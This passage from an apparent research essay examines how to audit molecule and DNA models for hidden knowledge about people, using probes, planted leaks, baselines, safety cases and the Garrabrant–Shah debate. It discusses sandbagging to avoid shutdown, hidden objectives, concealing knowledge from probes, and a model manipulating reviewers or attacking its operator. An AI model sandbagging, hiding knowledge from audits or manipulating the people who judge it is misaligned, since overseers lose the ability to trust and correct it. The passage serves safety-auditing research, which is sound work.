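For 20 detections out of 20, the lower bound on sensitivity is about 0.86. One miss in 20 lowers it to about 0.78, while 60 detections out of 60 raise it to about 0.95. In the earlier example, a negative result at a sensitivity of 0.86 would reduce the chance of a leak from 30% to about 6%.

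Similarly, to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, the researchers need 59 clean twins without a false alarm. They would therefore have to train more than a hundred models, which is practical only if the models are small or if they plant the leaks by briefly training copies of a single finished model.

That shortcut can make detection too easy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that linear probes could identify which of five hidden concepts researchers had trained into a set of language models. But the training and test data included activations from the same models, so the probes may partly have recognised individual models. To avoid this, the researchers should test on models that were not used to fit the probes. They should also give the clean copies the same amount of extra training on neutral material, or the audit may detect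 the extra training instead of the leak.

#### Planted leaks and natural ones

The bounds apply only to leaks like those planted. If the researchers produce 60 models with the same recipe and different random seeds, detecting the leak in all 60 is strong evidence about that recipe but weak evidence about any other kind of leak. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tests with planted behaviours can give very different results depending on how researchers trained the models. It is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

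Planted information can also be unusually easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes language models in which researchers had implanted false facts. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. A molecule model cannot answer such a question, but a planted leak might still stand out in its activations because it comes from one concentrated set of data. A natural leak would more likely come from faint patterns spread across millions of molecules.

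Researchers can partly address this by planting leaks of several strengths. Braun reports that an earlier probe, tested on language models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, reached an AUROC of only 0.54 for questions included once and 0.52 for questions included twice. Braun's own test covered two repetition levels in such models and found nothing at either. The models may have had no detectable trace of the questions, or the tests may have missed it. An audit of a scientific model should therefore report its sensitivity for each strength of leak and state the weakest leak it can reliably detect.

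The auditors should not know which twin contains the leak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team examined ten language models without knowing which ones had been trained to underperform on purpose. The researchers consider the exercise too small to estimate detection rates. Some techniques worked only after the researchers knew which models had been altered, and they consider those results weak evidence that the team would have succeeded with the same techniques.

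*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of language models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It also cites an earlier exercise in which three of four blinded teams found a hidden objective. All four teams examined the same planted objective, so the result does not mean that such audits detect 75% of hidden objectives.

### Probes fitted directly on the scientific model

Databases record authors' names, which laboratory measured a molecule, and when. Auditors can use these records as labels to fit probes directly on the target model's activations. Such a probe can detect a laboratory's style even if the language model gives every molecule the same score. Auditors cannot test for beliefs or intentions this way unless somebody has labelled them.

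The auditors have to compare such a probe with a classifier that receives only the raw input, as Garg did with text. If a simple classifier can identify the author from the molecule alone, an equally good probe does not show that the model has learned anything about authors.

The classifier in *Clever Hans in Chemistry* reached 27% on authorship from fingerprints alone, which is already a high baseline. A probe on MolFormer that reached 20% on the same task would be far better than guessing but would not show that MolFormer had made the author's style easier to detect. The baseline is even higher for plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories build and share. According to *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021), an earlier neural network trained on plasmid sequences identified the laboratory of origin 70% of the time and had it among its top ten guesses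 85% of the time.

Dates need special care because topics and methods change over the years, so a classifier can often separate old items from new ones without any access to the model. Braun notes that this has inflated the results of several tests for whether a language model was trained on a given text. In one of Braun's comparisons of older and newer texts, the accuracy of baseline probes varied by up to 29 percentage points between layers. Auditors who pick the best layer for a date probe should therefore make the same choice for its controls.

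A model may contain information about the author even if a probe does not beat the raw-input classifier. It may represent the author less accurately than a specialised classifier can, and still use that representation. Comparing the probe with the classifier guards against falsely claiming that the model has learned something about people, but it does not reduce the number of missed leaks.

#### What a model's activations add to the raw input

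Civale and colleagues show how to make the comparison more informative. They tested five DNA models on 57 classification tasks. They compared a baseline classifier that received only the counts of each six-letter DNA sequence in the input with one that received only the model's activations and one that received both.

| DNA model | Tasks on which the counts beat the activations | Average change in MCC from adding the activations to the counts |
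|---|---|---|
| NTv3-650M | 13 of 57 | +0.072 |
| Caduceus-Ph | 26 of 57 | +0.022 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 of 57 | −0.075 |

Adding the activations cannot remove information from the counts, so the negative values probably arise because the classifier had many more features to choose from and often chose unhelpful ones. Auditors could run the same test with fingerprints in place of the counts. If adding the activations helps the classifier predict the author, the model has made information available that the classifier could not get from the fingerprints alone.

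The researchers also rearranged the DNA sequences without changing any of the six-letter counts. For NTv3, the average MCC fell by 0.079 even after they refitted the probe. NTv3's activations therefore carried useful information about sequence order that the counts do not contain.

Direct probes also need the comparison with an untrained copy described earlier. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) used a protein model with random weights as a control, because similar proteins stay fairly close together even in an untrained network. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same comparison for time series models.

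Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy can change the conclusion even when the labels concern people. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested six models that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For three of the six, probes for emotion did at least as well on an untrained copy as on the trained model. The result was the same for stages of sleep. Someone who looked only at the trained models could have concluded that all six had learned to represent emotions.

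Auditors need more than one untrained copy of the model. Scores from two copies with different random weights differed by 0.03 on average, and in one case they were 0.857 and 0.741. With only the lower-scoring copy, auditors could mistake a chance result for something the model learned, and with only the higher-scoring one, they could dismiss a real leak.

#### Direct probes on Evo 2

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of direct probing in a scientific model. The researchers used Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters, to screen bacterial DNA for genes for resistance to antimicrobial drugs. They paired 2,229 resistance genes with other genes from the same genomes, nearly always of similar length and chemical composition. They kept each genome entirely in either the training data or the test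 data.

A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.888 and an attention probe reached 0.977, so an audit that used only the linear probe would have underestimated how much information the activations contain. The attention probe may have done better partly because it learned from one label for each stretch of DNA, while the linear probe learned from a label for every position. The linear probe also worked on simulated short fragments with sequencing errors, with an AUROC of 0.898.

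The careful pairing rules out several simple explanations, but Guntoro and colleagues do not report results for a classifier given only the DNA sequence. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the scores how much Evo 2's training contributed. This matters more for an audit than for screening, where the probe only has to work. Civale and colleagues found that simple counts did well against the smaller Evo2-1B, though on other tasks and with activations from the final layer. Guntoro and colleagues' probes also tested for a property of genes, so their success is not evidence that Evo 2 represents anything about people.

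In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the hidden layers of a genome model still carried signals about a category of data its developers had excluded from training.

Each target model needs its own probes and baselines, because results for one model may not apply to others in the same field. De Jong and colleagues' probes identified the medical centre with 99% accuracy for one pathology model but only 69% for another. Carretero and colleagues found that two models trained on both images and text were less dominated by the medical centre than models trained on images alone.

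### Feature dictionaries

Direct probes can find only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder can instead break the target model's activations into features without any labels. Auditors can then look at the molecules or sequences that activate each feature most strongly, and check whether they come from the same author, laboratory or period. This could reveal a habit that nobody had thought to look for and that has no name in English.

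Guntoro and colleagues also tried this with an existing dictionary for Evo 2, which turns the 4,096 activations at one layer into 32,768 features. Two of the features responded more strongly to genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than to other resistance genes. Overall, the dictionary gave less consistent results than the probes, but the probes had an advantage because the researchers had trained them on exactly this kind of data. The dictionary also failed to reproduce a substantial part of the activations on short fragments of DNA.

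Auditors cannot see anything that a dictionary fails to reproduce. They can also miss a concept that is spread over many features, each of which looks meaningless by itself. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites tests in which the features of sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform simple linear methods.

Testing a large dictionary of features can also produce many false alarms. If auditors tested 32,768 features for a link with one laboratory and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate for each, they would expect about 1,600 links by chance. They should therefore use one set of molecules to find promising features and another to test them. Guntoro and colleagues used the same data to select and display their features, so they describe the links only as candidates.

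A text-derived probe has the advantage of starting with a definite question. If it works, it can detect a weak direction for "what somebody believes" that would be hard to recognise among thousands of unnamed features. Auditors could also combine the two methods by checking which features a transferred probe relies on most, then examining the molecules that activate them.

### Comparing how fast two models learn

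Auditors can also look for leakage without reading activations, by training the target model further on a human-related task and comparing its progress with that of a clean twin. If the target has already learned something relevant about people, it should need fewer examples than the twin.

Suppose, for example, that the task is to predict which of two equally active molecules a team of chemists chose to develop, and that the target reaches 70% accuracy after 200 examples while the twin needs 800. Something the target learned in its earlier training has made the task easier. That conclusion holds whichever layer contains the knowledge and whatever form it takes, whereas a linear probe could miss the knowledge completely.

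The target's advantage might still come from better knowledge of chemistry, since the chosen molecules may be easier to make. The auditors therefore need control tasks that involve only chemistry, such as predicting how well a molecule dissolves. If the target learns these tasks no faster than the twin, its advantage on the human-related task is better evidence of leakage.

No published test of this kind appears to have looked for knowledge of people in a molecule model, but what a model learns in earlier training can persist through later training in other settings. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict one pseudorandom number generator and then trained on a larger, related one. The parts carried over from the first task were already well organised for the second and changed only slightly, while the new parts had to develop their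 organisation from scratch.

But trained models don't always have a head start. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* reduced the number of labels to 10% and found no general advantage for trained models over untrained ones. The study fitted only probes and left the models unchanged, so training the whole model further might have given a different result.

A suitable twin is hard to get for a real audit. The target would probably learn faster than an untrained model even without a leak, because it already knows chemistry. A twin trained on computer-generated molecules would avoid most traces of chemists but would learn somewhat different chemistry. The method would be easiest to test first in experiments with planted leaks, where the researchers already have a clean twin.

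### Using several methods together

The methods miss different things. The last column of the table assumes that the concept has a counterpart in the target model and that the alignment map carries it over.

| Method | What it can catch that a text-derived probe misses | What it can miss that a text-derived probe might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | a laboratory's style that does not affect the language model's score | beliefs or intentions that no database labels |
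| Feature dictionary | a variable that nobody thought to name | a weak concept lost in the dictionary or spread over many features |
| Learning-speed comparison | non-linear knowledge or knowledge spread over several layers | a concept that does not help with the chosen task |

A second negative test adds less evidence against a leak if it tends to miss the same leaks as the first. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the chance of a leak before testing is 30%. One negative result lowers that chance to about 15%. A second lowers it to about 7% if the tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 15% if both tests always miss the same leaks and raise the same false alarms.

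Two linear probes on the same layer will probably miss many of the same leaks. A linear probe and a learning-speed comparison should have fewer misses in common. Researchers can measure the overlap by planting leaks, running every method on the same twins, and counting the leaks that all the methods miss.

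## Whether the results can support a safety claim

If every probe gives a negative result, the developers of a molecule model may want to tell regulators that the model is safe because it has no knowledge of people. That claim depends on the steps of the argument from probe scores to safety. In other industries, engineers set out such steps in a document called a safety case.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

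A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries rely on safety cases. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, the argument applies to a particular training or deployment context, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition. The Institute says a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

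Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments for AI into four types:

- Inability: the system cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards.
- Control: the system cannot do it given the existing safeguards.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do it but consistently behaves well.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

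A safety claim based on probes that detect nothing is an inability argument, namely that the model cannot manipulate chemists because it lacks the knowledge it would need.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, present an inability argument for hacking. The top claim is that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They replace each risk model with tasks evaluators can score, such as exercises that require the system to find a string hidden in a computer. The system passes if it does not raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a more skilled attacker. At each step, they state their assumptions and list "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false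 despite the evidence.

A safety case based on an audit for leakage needs more steps than the hacking template, which measures what a system can do. The audit measures what a model represents, so the safety case must also connect those representations to the model's behaviour.

### Developers' use of safety cases in 2025 and 2026

*Safety Cases*, the AI Security Institute's list of its publications on the subject, includes three sketches from the first half of 2025, on control, alignment through debate, and safeguards against misuse. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares the policies of large developers. One policy calls for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them.

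In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set blocking thresholds.

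In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried about their tendency to list risks. An argument based on a list covers only what is on the list, and an audit based on a list of concepts has the same problem.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as one of its processes by November 2026. It also described several layers of protection, meant to make the company less dependent on any single safeguard. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covered a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set limit on capabilities. For the first limit, the criteria would focus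 on how well people can monitor the model.

These texts are about large general models. OpenAI explains that monitoring depends on what can be seen in a model's reasoning and actions. A molecule model writes no reasoning, so its overseers can monitor only its outputs and activations. Probes may therefore matter more for such a model than for a chatbot, but as one safeguard among several.

### The argument from silent probes

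Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The auditors' list contains every concept that the harmful behaviour would require.
2. In the language model, each probe detects the concept it was built for.
3. The alignment map carries each probe into the molecule model.
4. The auditors know the audit's sensitivity, and it is high.
5. If the audit detects no representation of a concept, the model has no knowledge of it that it can use.
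6. Without such knowledge, the model will not behave dangerously.
7. All of this stays true after further training, or once somebody joins the model to a language model.

The argument needs all seven. Goemans and colleagues note that their own template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions could give each one a probability and carry these through the structure. If each premise here had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all seven would be true with a probability of

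0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

If the seven premises were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.3% for the whole argument to reach 95%. They are probably not independent, because a poor map, for example, also lowers the sensitivity. Without assuming independence, seven premises at 90% each give a probability between 30% and 90% that the argument is sound. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails.

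### Whether the list of concepts is complete

Nobody has a complete list of what can be known about people. Auditors might test for knowledge of beliefs, goals and preferences, and miss that a model has learned which kinds of flaw reviewers overlook when they are tired. Goemans and colleagues have the same difficulty listing ways to attack computers, and they consider uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

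Testing the easiest harmful abilities reduces the problem, because a system that cannot help with a basic attack probably cannot help with a sophisticated one. In a molecule model, a laboratory's style should be easier to learn than a chemist's beliefs, since style shows directly in the structures. If a sensitive test found no representation of style, a representation of beliefs would be unlikely. But a good molecule model may well represent style, and that result would not rule out a representation of beliefs. The order of difficulty could also differ in some models. A model trained on one reviewer's decisions could learn the reviewer's blind spot without learning to distinguish any laboratories.

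Auditors can test thousands of text concepts, so they don't have to guess which ten matter. A language model can write labelled passages for each concept, and once the auditors have an alignment map, an ordinary laptop can transfer each new probe to the scientific model in well under a second. They could start with every verb of thinking, wanting and noticing in a dictionary. They would need stricter thresholds to limit false positives across so many tests, and a long list does not help with concepts that no molecule expresses.

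The hacking template also covers unlisted cases, by dividing attacks into conventional and novel ones, which together include all attacks by definition. Evaluators test for the conventional attacks. For novel ones, the developer monitors the system after release, commits to revising the safety case if something new appears, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Auditors could similarly divide knowledge of people into named and unnamed concepts and use probes only for the named ones. For the rest, they would need feature dictionaries, comparisons of learning speed and checks on the model's proposals during use.

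Whoever chooses the concepts can also influence the result. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that a system does badly on. An auditor under similar pressure could fill the list with concepts that no molecule can express, such as mistaken beliefs about milk, and report hundreds of probes that detected nothing. Outside experts should therefore choose the list, and the report should state how much the source probe's scores for each concept varied across the shared inputs.

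### Whether the probes work in both models

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes validity from reliability. A measure is valid if it reflects what people intend it to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A probe can be reliable without being valid, like Devbunova's standard probe, which consistently detected the layout of benchmark questions.

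This objection is most serious for probes of the self-model. The auditors can respond by including only probes that pass the checks in the language model and reporting which concepts they had to leave out. At present, the resulting safety claim would probably cover some kinds of belief and hardly anything about the self. It would be narrower than developers want, but it would not depend on probes already known to be doubtful.

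The premise about the alignment map has less support, since nobody appears to have tried even the phenol experiment, and success with phenols would not guarantee success with beliefs. Auditors could reasonably respond by testing the map on concepts that have progressively more to do with people. After phenols, they could try "a controlled drug". Governments decide which drugs to control, people write about those decisions, and official lists provide labels for the molecules. If the transferred probe separated controlled from uncontrolled drugs of similar structure, that would show that the map can carry a fact about human decisions, whereas separating only opioids from everything else would show that it can carry a chemical class.

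Even a series of successes would leave a gap between the last concept auditors can verify and the first they cannot. Planted leaks can partly close it, although natural leaks may be fainter or of a different kind. The hacking template handles a similar uncertainty by setting thresholds conservatively enough that somewhat better performance in the real world would still be acceptable. Auditors could likewise plant leaks much weaker than the weakest one they consider dangerous, and require the audit to detect them. This would allow for natural leaks that are fainter than expected, but not for those of a different kind.

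### From silent probes to a harmless model

A model can use knowledge that a linear probe does not detect. Othello-GPT played legal moves even though linear probes could barely detect the colours of the pieces on the board. A molecule model might also acquire the knowledge only during use. If it is given several molecules in one input, with a chemist's verdict on each, it could work out the chemist's preferences from those examples, even if no probe had detected them beforehand.

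The best reply is to add a test of behaviour. In the hacking template, evaluators train a system on examples of the dangerous task to make sure it shows its full ability. For a molecule model, the comparison of learning speeds would serve a similar purpose. Goemans and colleagues point out that such training can fail to bring out an ability if the examples are poor or the training does not carry over to new cases. But it would probably fail for different reasons from a probe, so the two tests are stronger together.

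Safety researchers worry that general models may sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly in a test, for instance to avoid being shut down. This is less of a concern with a narrow model. To hide its knowledge, a model would have to represent that a test is under way, what the testers are looking for and what they will do with the result. A language model can learn about all of these from its training text, which may include papers on probing, but a model trained on SMILES strings has almost no material from which to learn them. Training to predict hidden symbols also doesn't reward concealment, because nobody's reaction affects the model's score.

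This argument does not prove that a narrow model hides nothing, since it assumes that the model lacks some of the knowledge the audit is looking for. It does make deliberate hiding much less likely than in a general model, even before testing. Knowledge can also become hidden unintentionally. If developers discard every version that sets off a probe and train another, they select for versions that don't set off the probes, including those whose knowledge the probes miss. To guard against this, developers could keep some probes out of development and use them only once, on the final version.

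Even if a model knows nothing about people, it may not be safe, because many harms don't require that knowledge. For example, a model that designs poisons is dangerous if a poisoner uses it. A model might also learn about agents in general, such as opponents that respond to its moves, without learning that people exist. When Garrabrant discussed his ideas in public about two years after the essay with Kumar, an audience member suggested that such a system could attack whoever was running it, as long as the operator was an agent. Garrabrant agreed that reasoning about agents in general is worrying, though less so than reasoning about people.

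Developers can respond by limiting the conclusion to manipulation of the people who judge the model's output. Poisons then need a separate branch of the safety case, just as hacking is only one branch of a full case for a general system. The list of concepts would also have to include "an agent that responds to what the model does".

Researchers could also test this narrower conclusion directly. They could give chemists two sets of proposed molecules, one from the model and one from a clean twin, with the same number and severity of known flaws. If the chemists overlooked more flaws in the model's proposals, the model might be exploiting their habits, regardless of the probe results. If they overlooked the same number in both sets, the developers would have direct evidence against the harm, at least for those chemists and those flaws.

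### Further training and connections to a language model

An audit covers only the version of a model that was tested, and developers usually change their models. Suppose a company trains its molecule model further on chemists' ratings of its proposals. This rewards the model for predicting what those chemists approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid this kind of human modeling, and the earlier audit can't show whether the retrained model does it.

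A language model can bring in knowledge of people faster than any such training. There are at least three ways to join the two:

| Connection | What changes in the molecule model | What happens to the audit's result |
|---|---|---|
| The language model sends a molecule and receives a prediction | nothing | still true of the molecule model, but not of the combined system |
| A trained adapter passes activations to the language model | nothing | still true, but variables that had no use before may now have one |
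| Both models train together | its weights | no longer applies |

An adapter is a small trained network that converts one model's activations into a form that another can use. It does much the same job as an alignment map but becomes part of the product. Suppose the molecule model represents a laboratory's style but does not use it. The language model may have been trained on that laboratory's papers, its director's interviews and its rivals' criticisms. Once an adapter connects them, the combined system could recognise the laboratory from a molecule and tailor its explanation to what the director likes to hear. Neither model could do this alone, so even if an audit correctly found the style harmless in the molecule model, that finding would not hold for the product.

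Kasirzadeh lists models embedded in larger AI systems among six problems that developers' safety frameworks neglect. Developers have a strong commercial incentive to embed scientific models in this way, because chemists want to discuss molecules in English, and systems like TxGemma-Chat already let them.

Developers can reply by limiting the claim to one version of the model and one use, and by repeating the audit after every change. The revision procedure in the hacking template is meant for this. If the system includes a language model, the developers would have to drop the inability argument about people and rely on control instead. For instance, they could allow the molecule model to pass on only a predicted binding strength, rounded to one decimal place, which leaves little room for information about laboratories.

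Neither reply works well once developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further or build an adapter for it. Goemans and colleagues observe that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, so making a safety case for one requires more foresight. Outside researchers already have access to a version of MolFormer. A safety case for such a model would have to cover the systems that other people might build with it, and negative probe results are no evidence about those systems.

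### What a positive or a negative result would establish

The claim that a model knows nothing about people covers every possible fact, in every form, at every layer and for every input. One confirmed exception would refute it. A positive probe result counts as confirmed only after it has passed the comparisons with untrained copies of the model and with a classifier that receives only the raw input. Negative results cannot prove the claim, however many there are, because the probes test only some facts, forms and inputs.

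| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed response to a laboratory's style | the model does represent something about people | whether it uses the style, and whether that could do harm |
| Confirmed response to a reviewer's blind spot, with an effect on the output | the model uses knowledge of what a person overlooks | how often this leads to harmful proposals |
| Silence, with measured sensitivity | leaks like the planted ones are less likely | other concepts, inputs and kinds of leak |
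| Silence, with unknown sensitivity | almost nothing | whether there is any leak |

A confirmed positive does not show that a model is dangerous. Many useful molecule models probably represent some laboratory style, which would make the claim that a model "knows nothing about people" false for them without threatening safety. Developers should not put this claim in a safety case, because it is easy to refute and stronger than safety requires.

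A claim that the evidence could bear might look like this, with invented figures:

> Version 3.1 of this model showed no response to 40 named concepts at any layer when given single SMILES strings of drug-like molecules. The same audit detected all 20 planted leaks in which a test model had learned an invented reviewer's blind spot. We make no claim about other kinds of leak, other inputs, later versions, or systems that combine this model with another.

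The following claim goes beyond any result the audit could produce:

> This model has no knowledge of people or of itself, so it cannot deceive or manipulate anyone.

The bounded claim could support one part of a safety case, though it does not itself mention safety. The other parts would include evidence about the model's proposals, about poisons and about who has access to the weights. No developer could make even the bounded claim today, because no one has yet tested whether the probes transfer from text to molecules.

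### Garrabrant and Shah on the cost of avoiding human models

Developers also have to decide whether a model without knowledge of people is worth building. Garrabrant debated this with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in the public discussion mentioned above. Both thought that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, and that a plan based only on AI for science and engineering would probably not work. They disagreed about how good the alternative is.

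Garrabrant's main reason had changed since the essay and now concerned what overseers can tell apart. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore give overseers a rule they could check. Probes for human concepts are one possible way to check it, and the case for the ban is weaker if the probes often miss those concepts.

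Shah was more optimistic about oversight and objected that avoiding human models has its own drawback. Overseers can give feedback on a system's results alone, or also on how it reached them. Feedback on the process helps them ensure that a system reasons in ways they understand and accept, but it also carries a lot of information about people. Shah conceded this last point, which he had not fully appreciated before the debate. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, but would add only about 1% for a marketing system, whose task is already about people.

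Without feedback on the process, a system has to find its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution. Its reasoning could then be strange to people and hard to inspect. Garrabrant accepted this as a real danger. He considered the two risks different in kind, wasn't sure which was greater, and wanted researchers to work on both because no existing plan satisfied him. He also thought work on avoiding human models was much more neglected.

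They also discussed how the risks change as systems become more capable. Shah thought a scientific system without human models would be the safer option if it were somewhat more intelligent than people, since it could hardly plan a successful betrayal. If it were far more intelligent, he feared it more than the alternative, because it might have goals, want resources and quickly start to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. Garrabrant replied that he wanted to use these systems only long enough to reach a safer position. By the end, Shah was slightly more interested in the approach but still would not have put resources into it. He thought the usual path, with human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

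Shah's objection has little force for a model like MolFormer, which learns by predicting symbols in molecule strings. Nobody gives it feedback on its reasoning, so keeping information about people out of its data doesn't reduce that kind of oversight. The objection is stronger for a system that plans research over many steps, because developers would want to correct its reasoning as well as its answers. Each correction would teach the system something about the people correcting it, and a good audit for leakage should detect that.

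Garrabrant also offered a rough idea of what a check should measure, namely whether the system's internals share information with facts about people. A participant thought this too low a bar and wanted to discount physics and other background facts first. Garrabrant agreed that he did not mean plain shared information as the actual measure. In information theory, the participant's version is the conditional mutual information

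I(Z; H | C)

where Z stands for the model's activations, H for a fact about people, such as who made a molecule, and C for the background facts. It measures how much the activations reveal about H to someone who already knows C.

The result depends heavily on what goes into C. If C is empty, every trace of a chemist in a molecule counts, even one that the model just copies from its input. If C is the complete molecule, the value is always zero for a model that processes one molecule at a time. Such a model computes its activations from the molecule alone, so they can't add any information to C, even if the model has learned a great deal about chemists. A useful C is somewhere in between. It might contain the molecule's chemical class and the protein it was tested on. The auditors have to choose C before the test, and the safety case has to include a justification for the choice.
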